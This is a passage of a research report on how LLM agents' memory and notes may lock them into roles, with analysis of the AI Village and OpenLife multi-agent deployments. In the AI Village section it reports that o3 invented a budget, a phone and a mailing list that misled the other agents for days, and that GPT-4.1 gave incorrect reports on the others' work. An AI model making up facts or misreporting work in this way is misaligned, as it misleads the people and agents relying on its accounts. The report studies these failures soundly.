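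Forgetting can strengthen lock-in, because an agent that has lost its last note about emails has nothing to prompt it to work on them again. Shared notes prevent lock-in only if they are unsigned, because an agent can still see from signed notes that it is the one who writes the posts.

Researchers can test which rule fits by planting notes in the memory of fresh copies of an agent. With eight notes about posts and two about emails, the agent should choose another post 80 percent of the time under the proportional rule and 94 percent under the squared rule. The model also assumes that agents ignore one another's choices, and memory length can have other effects when they don't. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of how agents settle on shared conventions, suggests that longer memory combined with centralized communication speeds up agreement among neighbors but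 risks leaving separate clusters with different conventions.

### Summaries and other agents' notes

Agents usually compress a long stretch of work into a few lines rather than saving a note for each job, and this can turn a slight preference into a role. Suppose A spent 25 of its last 40 actions on posts and 15 on emails, and summarizes them as "I run our social media". Its record of the period is now 100 percent posts instead of 62 percent, and its next prompt doesn't mention the emails. Such a summary has much the same effect as the squared rule. Project Sid's instruction to keep the current subgoal worked in a similar way, with a one-line memory.

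The other agents can then store the title too. If A introduces itself in the chat as the social media lead, B may save the note "A handles social media". B will then probably leave the posts alone and forward questions about them to A. If A later loses its own notes, it can relearn its job from B's messages. The agents never negotiated this arrangement, but the role now depends on their interaction as well as on A's memory.

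Summarizing an agent's history can also weaken its influence on later behavior. Choi and colleagues gave a new model its predecessor's history in full, without the reasoning, or as a summary. For the two Qwen models, removing the reasoning and summarizing the history each led the new model to adopt fewer of its predecessor's habits in all three environments. A summary may therefore preserve the name of a job but lose the way the agent did it. An agent could still call itself the social media lead after it has stopped checking its links, so that its declared role no longer matches its enacted one.

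### The lock-in score in a simulated village

The lock-in scores of 0.972 and 0.985 near the beginning of this report come from *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*. Its simulation, CAREB-MAS, ran 18 agents on DeepSeek-V3 for 30 rounds, five times per condition. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In each round, the agents formed communities and discussed who should do what, and then each agent divided its labor among three resources. Each community pooled its output and shared it according to its members' preferences. In one condition, every agent started with equal skills in all three resources (2, 2, 2). In the other, each group of six started with a specialty, such as (4, 1, 1).

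The paper interprets the scores as evidence of stable specialization, but it defines the score in two ways. One appendix defines it as the cosine similarity between an agent's skills and its consumption preferences, and another as the similarity between its skills and its division of labor. Because cosine similarity compares only proportions, an agent that is equally skilled at every task and divides its labor equally among them scores a perfect 1 under the second definition, although it does not specialize.

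Agents in the simulation also learn by doing. After each round, an agent's skill in a resource rises by the share of labor it put into that resource. Under the labor definition, three agents that start with equal skills and never change their division of labor would score as follows.

| Division of labor in every round | Score in round 1 | Score in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One third on each resource | 1.00 | 1.00 |
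| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| Everything on one resource | 0.58 | 0.996 |

The generalist always has the highest score. Any agent that keeps repeating the same division of labor ends up near 1, because its skills gradually come to match the proportions of its past labor. The score therefore measures whether agents keep dividing their labor the same way. The reported rise gives a little information about specialization, since the scores of agents that divided their labor equally from the start could not have risen.

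The simulation gives each agent random consumption preferences and includes them in its system prompt, so even agents with equal skills were not identical. If an agent wants the three resources in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, and divides its labor in those proportions every round, its score rises from 0.85 to 0.997 without help from other agents. If that is what happened, the random preferences determined the roles.

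Learning by doing also gives the agents a practical reason to keep their roles. Output equals the labor spent on a resource times log(1 + skill). After ten rounds of full-time work on one resource, an agent's skill in it is 12, and an hour of labor on it produces 2.3 times as much as an hour on either of the others. The agents see their skills when they propose how to divide the labor.

The paper's ablations do not establish the cause. A version without the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity scored 0.979, compared with 0.971 for the full one, and the paper concludes that stable specialization is largely native to the language models. But no version removed learning by doing or the agents' memory. The comparison also lists identical results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on lock-in, authority and proposals, to the last decimal, so one model's results may be a copy of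 the other's. The paper defines a measure of how concentrated each agent's labor was in the last rounds, which a claim of specialization needs, but reports no result for it. As it stands, the 0.972 is evidence that agents with equal skills settle into lasting habits, but not that they specialize.

### Whether memory alone is enough

In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) proposes that differences in memory alone can produce a stable division of labor. A cognitive cell is a small language model with fixed weights, a limited memory and a channel for messages. Ferreira would keep the cell the same in every experiment and vary only the number of cells, their connections and the rules they follow.

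The hypothesis is that stable roles appear once population and task pressure pass a critical level. A group with roles should also do better than any group of the same size without them, and its members should together fill more roles than one cell could. A positive result would mean that groups can specialize without different base models.

Nobody appears to have tested this yet. Ferreira's experiments, with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, covered voting, communication and relaying facts. They confirm that the loop needs a random difference between cells to start. Identical cells with identical inputs made the same errors at temperature zero. For the smaller model, the correlation between the cells' errors fell from about 0.82 to 0.37 as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.3.

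The urn model shows that private notes can be enough to produce the lasting differences between agents that the hypothesis predicts. They cannot explain the critical population size, because an agent that sees only its own notes behaves the same way whether it has two colleagues or two hundred. If an experiment found such a threshold, the agents would have to be responding to one another, through messages or through the shared task, so memory alone could not explain the result.

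Ferreira proposes to detect roles from the entropy of the role distribution, which would leave persistence unmeasured, as it did in Project Sid.

### Wiping, exchanging, restarting and planting

Four tests can show whether an agent's notes are holding it in its role.

| Test | Result if the notes hold the role | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe A's notes and restart A | Over many restarts, A takes each of three equally attractive jobs about a third of the time | Other agents' notes, open accounts and A's old posts can lead it back to the same job |
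| Exchange A's notes with B's | The jobs move with the notes | The notes may include a password, so that access moves too |
| Restart the group many times from the same saved state | Restarts from the beginning end in different jobs, and restarts from a late state end in the same ones | Personas or accounts can make even the early restarts agree |
| Plant a different first job in A's notes | A's later work shifts toward the planted job | A may take the planted note for an instruction |

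Each test needs a sham version, like the sham exchange of base models. The wipe should also be run both on A alone and on every agent in the group. If A returns to its job after losing only its own notes, but not after everyone has lost theirs, the other agents were keeping it in that job.

In the urn model, an agent whose planted first job is a post will spend two thirds of its time on posts on average, and one whose first job is an email will spend one third. The predicted effect of the first job is therefore a gap of 1/3, compared with 0 if notes had no influence and 1 if the first job determined all later ones. Restarts from successive saved states can also show when roles lock in, which happens at about the point where the restarted groups begin to agree.

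No published experiment appears to have used any of these tests on jobs that agents chose for themselves. The closest is *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), a study of 50 agents with different personas on three simulated social platforms. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B and wrote their own memories. They had no tasks or shared goal, so the study can show whether an agent's behavior depends on its memory, but not whether its job does.

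In one experiment, researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, gave its memory to 20 other agents, and tested copies of them on 105 measures of personality and behavior. On a scale where ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent averaged 0.90, agents with an ordinary persona and the authoritarian memory averaged 0.60. Agents with an authoritarian persona and an ordinary memory averaged 0.57. Either the persona or the memory alone moved an agent more than halfway to the authoritarian agent's score. All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent, so the balance between persona and memory might be different with another one.

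The swaps made inside the running world are more relevant to roles. Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas in place. They compared the next 24 hours with an unchanged copy of the world. With Leonard's record, Jacquelynn addressed 1,148 messages to other agents, 37 percent of them to Leonard's regular partners, compared with 53 messages in the unchanged copy. Leonard's main partner, Mary, addressed 574 messages to his account in the unchanged copy. After the swap, Mary addressed none to it and started writing to Jacquelynn's account instead.

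The closest thing to a role in this world is an agent's choice between public posts and direct messages. Alisch and colleagues swapped two agents' saved memories and conversation histories in four trials, and the recipients moved on average 93 percent of the way toward the other agent's mix of posts and messages. When they swapped personas instead, the recipients moved only 13 percent on average. The agents' activity levels shifted by about the same amount in both cases. These averages come from two pairs of agents in one world, and the saved memories were always swapped together with the conversation history, so the memories may account for only part of the effect.

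Some traces of the past also remained outside the agents' records. The agent that received Jacquelynn's record kept replying to Mary's posts because Leonard's account still followed Mary. In the fundraiser, accounts, sent emails and published posts would likewise preserve a role after a memory wipe, so a researcher has to reset them too or count them as part of the memory.

Alisch and colleagues also ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions. In each run, an average of about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs of agents developed lasting contact, defined as at least seven hours in a row. Over the ten runs, 544 different pairs did so at least once, 370 of them in only one run. Another 23 pairs formed in four or more runs, compared with about 12 expected from differences in how sociable the agents were. The starting conditions therefore made some partnerships more likely, but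 which pairs formed in a given run was mostly accidental. Ten runs with Llama 4 Scout as the base model showed no such excess. A report about roles could make the same comparison by counting how often each agent gets the same job across restarts.

The fourth test remains open. El Kandoussi changed the speaking order, but his agents had no jobs to choose, and the experimenters set the roles in *ExRole*.

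### When lock-in helps and when it harms

A role that persists through memory can be worth keeping. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that has to relearn the layout of the code and retries a fix that already crashed the program. An agent with memory that stays in one part of the work avoids this repetition, and saves the tokens it would need to read about another part.

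In Choi and colleagues' handovers, Qwen3.5-4B completed 28.6 percent of the remaining tasks on average when it continued from the complete history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. It completed only 12.5 percent when the history left out the reasoning, and 14.7 percent when it was given as summaries. The larger model did worse with the smaller one's complete history (23.7 percent) than with summaries of it (29.9 percent). A detailed history is therefore useful if the agent that wrote it worked well. The same condition applies when an agent reads its own notes from a week in which it did the job badly.

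An agent with a long history is slow to change roles. Suppose A has 80 notes about posts and 20 about emails when the posts stop bringing in donations. If its notes record only what it did, then under the urn model A still posts four times out of five. It would have to write 60 emails in a row to have equal numbers of each kind of note. If it had eight notes about posts and two about emails, six emails would be enough. Notes that record results, such as "no donations from Reddit since Tuesday", give the agent a reason to change that does not depend on the count.

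Other agents' notes can also leave a job undone. If A stops posting but B and C still have a note that A handles social media, neither of them takes over. The log would show a gap in the posts while every agent's memory lists the job as filled. Dating each claim about who does what, and having agents check old claims against recent activity, would reduce this risk.

Researchers can distinguish useful lock-in from arbitrary lock-in by editing the notes of two copies of an agent. They delete the job titles from one copy's notes but leave the knowledge, such as which subreddits allow fundraising posts, and do the reverse for the other. If only the copy with the knowledge keeps its job, the agent was staying in the role because of what it knew. If only the copy with the titles keeps its job, the role was an early accident that persisted because the agent kept rereading its title.

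## Judging the AI Village campaigns, a field record without controls

Most of the tests described so far require rerunning the agents with one thing changed. AI Digest ran each AI Village campaign once, on the open internet, with real donors and guests, so nobody can rerun them. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* calls the Village closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, and the Village's organizers agree. Anyone judging a claim about roles there has to rely on the organizers' accounts, the logs and the agents' own writing.

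### The set-up and its three kinds of source

The Village began on 2 April 2025 with four agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. Each agent is named after its base model, so "o3" below refers to both the agent and the model. They ran for about two hours a day, and viewers could still write in their chat. Binksmith explains that the agents' notes persist when the organizers set a new goal, so an agent that stays carries its history from one campaign to the next. The organizers also send one to four steering messages in a typical week. The Village has since grown to more than 15 agents, usually in two chat rooms, one for the strongest model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

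AI Digest staff wrote the recaps of the main campaigns. Claude models wrote the timeline summaries and the agents' biographies, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. The warning is justified, since the biography in AI Digest's *GPT-4o* describes that agent as working "through Day 190", while the same page lists its departure as 15 April 2025. The remaining sources are saved notes and some public posts written by the agents themselves.

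### The charity campaign of 2025

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which works on malnutrition, and later added Malaria Consortium for European donors. According to Tekofsky, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the donation page, opened a Twitter account and kept posting on it. It also hosted a public question session, sent a press release and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same work but failed to set up a donation page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. The agents tried to split the social media platforms among themselves. o1 took Reddit and commented there to earn the right to post, until Reddit suspended it as a bot.

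AI Digest replaced GPT-4o, which kept pausing itself, with GPT-4.1 on day 12, o1 with o3 on day 13, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23. GPT-4.1 wrote documents that nobody used and incorrect reports on what the other agents were doing, and the organizers eventually prompted it to go to sleep. o3 mostly made images. After the agents had repeatedly failed to share files, Gemini shared a banner through the file-sharing service LimeWire.

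The campaign raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. The target was $7,000, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. Tekofsky credits the agents with a divide-and-conquer approach to social media, but adds that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a working campaign going. The agents planned a division of labor but mostly did not carry it out.

### The event of June 2025

The agents' next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They had proposed the story themselves, and they adopted the event from a suggestion on Twitter after the organizers hinted that a story alone was a modest aim. On 18 June, people gathered in a San Francisco park to hear the story and vote on how it continued. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports 23 attendees, and Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story aloud, recalls "20-odd people" in *PRIMARY HOPE*.

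The recap describes a division of labor in which GPT-4.1 wrote the story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, Gemini made art, and o3's main task was to find a venue. Over 26 days, o3 sent only one of the eight emails to venues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through, sent four.

o3 also invented a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people. The others recorded some of these inventions in their notes, and all four agents spent four days looking for the list. The organizers finally told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built the sign-up form, promoted the event on Twitter and found Schiavo there.

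### Two campaigns in 2026

For the Village's first anniversary, AI Digest set the charity goal again and limited it to one room to make the group resemble the original four. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reproduces the opening message, which included "You are a team, so remember to collaborate!" Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Doctors Without Borders. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined later, bringing the group to six.

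The agents raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, because viewers had supplied most of the donations in 2025 and could no longer join the chat. The totals are therefore very weak evidence of how well either group divided its work.

In June 2026, AI Digest asked four agents, each running a model from a different developer, to organize an event in San Francisco. This time Schiavo was available to help for a week with a budget of $1,000. Fifteen people came, although more than 70 had signed up. A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, joined during the preparations and tested the materials by playing a shy guest. According to the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), it missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model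 under a US export control directive.

### Claimed jobs and documented work

The table lists the agents whose jobs the sources describe in most detail. "Staff" means a recap by AI Digest's staff, "machine" a machine-written page, and "agent" an agent's own notes or post.

| Agent and base model | Claimed job | Documented actions | Failures | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 2025 donation page, Twitter, press release; event sign-up form | Drafted a thank-you email to an invented address | Staff |
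| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | Tried the same tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Could not set up a donation page | Staff |
| o1 | Reddit | Reddit comments, attempts to email the press | Suspended by Reddit; press release unsent after six days | Staff, machine |
| GPT-4o | None | Checked donation totals, answered questions on Twitter | Paused itself for hours | Staff, machine |
| GPT-4.1 | Audit and logging | Reports, story text, social media posts | Wrong reports, repeated messages | Staff, machine, agent |
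| o3 | Venue and logistics | Images, donation tracker, one venue email | Invented a budget and a mailing list | Staff, machine, agent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Shared a banner, made art for the event | Most of its art never reached the others | Staff |
| Claude Opus 4 | None | Four venue emails, a live correction to the story | Made a QR code from the wrong file | Staff |
| GPT-5.4 | Data files and outreach on X | YouTube channel, updates to the website | About ten followers on X | Staff, machine, agent |
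| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Website and games | Donation page, promotional video, essays | Series of self-retractions by Opus 4.7 | Staff, machine, agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Forums and articles | Posts on message boards for agents | Few human readers on those boards | Staff, agent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only operator of the graphical browser | Posts on public sites | Could not pass as a human writer | Staff, agent |
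| Claude Fable 5 | Testing with fresh eyes | Tested event materials, built a web app | Absent on the night | Machine |

The sources do not always agree on an agent's job, even for the same weeks. Tekofsky calls o3 "The Artist", but the biography in AI Digest's *o3* has it doing infrastructure work from the start, including the donation tracker. Both may be accurate about different tasks. The biography covers o3's whole stay until November 2025, and o3's final notes list its role as "DevOps custodian", so someone who reads the whole history may read the later job back into the early weeks. Records from April 2025 alone are the best evidence of what o3 did that month.

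Which agent was the press officer may depend on whether we count finished work or time spent. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with sending a press release, but the biography in AI Digest's *o1* describes o1 trying for six days to email one, so o1 may have spent more time on the task.

The biography pages also list each agent's five most recent computer sessions by title, which allows a rough check against the claimed jobs.

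- Three of o1's five sessions were about the press, and none were about Reddit.
- All five of GPT-4o's were about the question session on Twitter, which Tekofsky credits to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* prints notes in which the agent lists its role as audit and logging. One of its five sessions was an audit, three were about posting on Instagram or Twitter, and one was about the story.

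Five sessions out of roughly 100 to 140 per agent are a tiny sample, and all of them come from the agents' last days. Still, they cast doubt on the labels for all three agents. A proper count would cover every session and use coders who don't know the agents' names.

Counting messages would give a different picture, because GPT-4.1 sent 46 an hour, many of them near-identical status reports. AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* attributes such differences mostly to the speed of the companies' servers and the harness. Messages per hour are therefore poor evidence that an agent took on the job of reporting.

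Requests between agents may be more useful evidence. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, o3 made 192 requests of other agents and received 51, while the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 24 and received 116. Other agents followed through on 71 percent of o3's requests. If these counts are accurate, o3 directed others and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took direction, though neither role was part of the job the agent had claimed. Researchers would have to check how AI Digest defines a request before relying on these numbers.

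### Checking the possible causes

None of the opening messages that AI Digest has published for these campaigns assigned any agent a job, but the organizers steered the agents later. In 2025 they urged the agents to stop writing documents, and in 2026 to do more than post links. Such messages can end one job and create another. The 2026 instruction to collaborate also makes it harder to call any division of work spontaneous, although it does not say who should do what.

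**Accounts and tools.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the Twitter account it posted from, so having the login can explain why it kept the job of posting but not why it started. In *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website*, a post about the 2026 campaign, Gemini 3.1 Pro says it became the only operator of the graphical browser because its teammates' displays froze. If that is accurate, a technical fault directly caused the specialization. It would be easy to check in the logs whether the others went back to the browser when their displays recovered.

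On the last day of the 2025 campaign, o3 copied donation updates into the chat by hand. According to AI Digest's machine-written summary, it did so because only o3 could open its own spreadsheets. A reader who saw only the chat might have thought the team had chosen o3 as its record-keeper.

**Human suggestions.** Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a profile picture with ChatGPT in the Village's first week because a viewer suggested it. Such suggestions continued after the chat was closed to viewers. In 2026, a human supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and suggested that the team build a game. gemini-3-1-pro later listed games among the specialties of the two Claude Opus agents without mentioning any outside suggestion. To find out whether an agent came up with its own job, a researcher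 needs every message that reached the agents, including emails and comments on their websites.

In its 2026 comparison, AI Digest finds that model families have distinctive patterns, such as Sonnet models doing well on social media and GPT models doing badly. The comparison rests on very few cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran Twitter in 2025, but GPT-5.4 ran it in 2026, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the group, so the job did not stay with the same model family. A Claude model set up the donation page in both years, but two of the first four agents were Claude models each time, so random assignment would produce this result one time in four.

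Nearly every model has had only one seat in the Village at a time, so the effects of the model can't be separated from those of the seat. The one exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which AI Digest also ran as a second agent in a harness based on Claude Code. Binksmith reports that his team noticed no major difference in competence between the two over four months. The two agents also sent similar numbers of messages, 15.6 and 12.3 an hour, while agents across the Village ranged from about 5 to 46. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two agents' jobs, which would be a version of the earlier test with one model in two seats.

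The phantom mailing list is strong evidence that a false statement by one agent can enter the others' notes and direct their work for days. A claim about who does which job could spread the same way. GPT-4.1's notes list o3 as the owner of venues and logistics. But the other agents sent seven of the eight venue emails, so being listed as the owner did not keep others from doing o3's job.

Rewriting the notes can also change what an agent does. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed some discussion threads to avoid because agents there were only talking to one another. When it compressed its notes, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", and the agent kept avoiding the threads. AI Digest found this by comparing the notes before and after compression, and researchers could track job titles in the same way.

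The best evidence of interaction between the agents comes from the day of the June 2026 event. Gemini 3.5 Flash announced that it would remove test entries from a wall of guests' contributions. GPT-5.5 prepared a backup script for the job and promised not to run it unless asked. In the threshold model, an agent responds only to the backlog, so it would have no reason to wait. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably responding to Gemini's announcement.

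Later, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was paused, Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out two spam entries on the wall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in the other chat room, removed them. That takeover is weaker evidence because the spam alone could have prompted it.

The agents also duplicated work that day. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both wrote the same guide for helpers, and according to the summary, such things happened several times. A researcher with the logs could count how often an agent starts a task that another has just claimed, and compare that with how often agents start similar unclaimed tasks. All these episodes come from a machine-written summary, so the researcher would first need to find them in the logs.

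### What the replacements can tell us

In principle, replacing an agent shows whether its job depends on the seat, the model or the group. AI Digest made five replacements in the two campaigns of 2025. In the charity campaign, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o, o3 replaced o1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the event campaign, o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 later replaced o4-mini. Even the dates of these last two are uncertain, because the timeline summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) puts them three days apart and the agents' own pages put them one day apart.

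Most of the successors took up different work from their predecessors. o3 made images rather than posting on Reddit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a file-sharing problem. o4-mini spent its single day asking the others for status updates, according to AI Digest's *o4-mini*, and Claude Opus 4 looked for venues and facilitators. Only GPT-4.1 did work similar to its predecessor's, as both checked and recorded the campaign's state.

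This pattern is compatible with almost every explanation. Each replacement changed the base model and, according to the summary of the 2025 campaign, the newcomer started from scratch, so it probably did not inherit the old notes either. A job that depended on either the model or the notes would therefore have ended. AI Digest also chose which agents to replace, often because they worked badly, so some jobs had already failed. For example, o1 lost its Reddit account before AI Digest replaced it.

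If the agents had been filling gaps, we would expect another agent to take over Reddit after o1's suspension. Tekofsky's recap mentions no such takeover. This is only slight evidence against gap-filling, because GPT-4o had also run into security blocks on Reddit, so perhaps none of the agents could have taken over.

### What a reader can conclude

From these sources, it is fairly safe to conclude that AI Digest did not assign jobs in its opening messages for the 2025 campaigns, and that the agents did not divide the work cleanly, since they duplicated the donation page and others did most of one agent's venue job. The sources also show that model family alone did not determine every job, because a Sonnet model handled Twitter one year and a GPT model did the next.

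We cannot tell whether a particular agent's job came from its base model, its notes, its accounts or chance. Each campaign is a single run, and even random choice would nearly always put some of the agents in different jobs, so differences in their jobs alone are not evidence for any cause. The June 2026 episode with the backup script is evidence that one agent adjusted to another, but not that such adjustments produced lasting roles.

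The agents' own accounts should carry the least weight. In a forum post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named DeepSeek among the agents collaborating on the 2026 campaign, but the summary of that period places DeepSeek-V3.2 in the other room, where agents were playing a role-playing game. gemini-3-1-pro credited Claude Sonnet 4.6 with more than 34 articles on ClawPrint, a blogging platform for agents, and the Opus agents with building the website. According to AI Digest's comparison, Opus also wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, or 99.9 percent. By that count Opus would be a specialist in commenting, a role that gemini-3-1-pro's account omits.

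### The OpenLife deployment

OpenLife has one advantage over the Village because some of its models run two agents each. Its six agents had run for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026. Two of them, sami and uro, use Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne use Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called me uses GPT-5.4, and nyx uses the small open model Gemma 4 26B. sami writes essays, which it compiled into a book that one stranger bought for $5, while uro has composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Since sami and uro share a base model, the model alone cannot explain why their work differs.

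Many other things might explain why the agents differ. sami was the first agent, so it had more time to build up notes and contacts, which may also be why the others address it most often. Each agent writes its own description of who it is, and its harness puts that description back into its context at every start. The designers asked each agent to keep itself going on a limited budget, so the agents had no common goal and were not dividing up a shared job.

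*OpenLife* measures how well the agents' texts separate into clusters, one for each agent, to test whether the agents became more distinct. The separation was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then stayed well above its starting level. This pattern appeared only in text that agents produced without a message prompting them. In the group chat, the agents remained hard to tell apart, so a researcher who looked only at chat logs would have missed the difference.

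The designers changed the system throughout this period. In late April they removed default instructions that described the agent as an assistant without goals of its own and kept it silent when idle. On 9 May they began paying each agent an allowance of $15 a day. They also added software modules, often because the agents asked for them. Their charts mark the dates of these changes without showing their effects. As noted earlier, the designers concede that they cannot cleanly distinguish emergence from the effects of their own reframing. That caveat should also apply to the separation between agents, which grew over the same weeks.

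The existing data allow a better test without a new run. If the base model matters most, the texts of sami and uro, which share a model, should be more similar to each other than to those of agents on other models. The same should hold for liv and ne. If the texts within each pair differ as much as those of any other two agents, notes and starting conditions probably matter more. Two pairs are a very small sample, however.

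### Making a field record informative

AI Digest has made much of this work possible by sharing its logs with researchers on request. Its *AI Village dataset* covers the agents' actions since 2 April 2025, including the weeks of the campaigns. Researchers could start with questions that need no experiment, because the Village has pursued a new goal almost every week and many agents have taken part in dozens of them. If o3 keeps taking the infrastructure work across unrelated goals, chance within one campaign cannot fully explain the pattern, though o3's notes and model still could.

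The memory resets that follow every 40 actions or so offer a natural experiment. Researchers can compare how often an agent continues its current job when its new notes mention that job and when they don't. If it continues equally often either way, the notes are not keeping it in its role. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may leave out of its notes a job it was about to drop anyway.

To make future campaigns easier to interpret, an organizer could log a few more things:

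- every message from outside that an agent reads, with the time it read it
- who holds each account, password and working tool, and when that changes
- each version of an agent's notes and prompt
- every change that the organizers make to the harness, the prompt or the membership of the group
- failed tool calls and pauses

Organizers can also add some comparisons without making the Village a fully controlled experiment. They can give a model two seats in the same room, as AI Digest nearly did with Claude Opus 4.5, but use the same harness for both. When a new model replaces an old one, they can randomly assign it the old agent's notes, its accounts, both or neither. This is a rougher version of the seat exchange described earlier, and over a year of new models it would produce a useful number of cases. They could also introduce harness changes in one room a week before the other, so that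 the second room serves as a comparison.

Repeating a campaign with several separate groups would let the organizer see whether the same model takes the same job each time, which the organizer could not see from a single campaign. Binksmith puts the Village's costs at about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents, or roughly $150 per agent per week. At that rate, ten groups of four agents could pursue the same goal for a week for about $6,000. A public fundraiser would be a bad choice because the groups would compete for the same donors, and the novelty that helped in 2025 would be gone. Building a website for a fictional charity would involve similar jobs without the competition.
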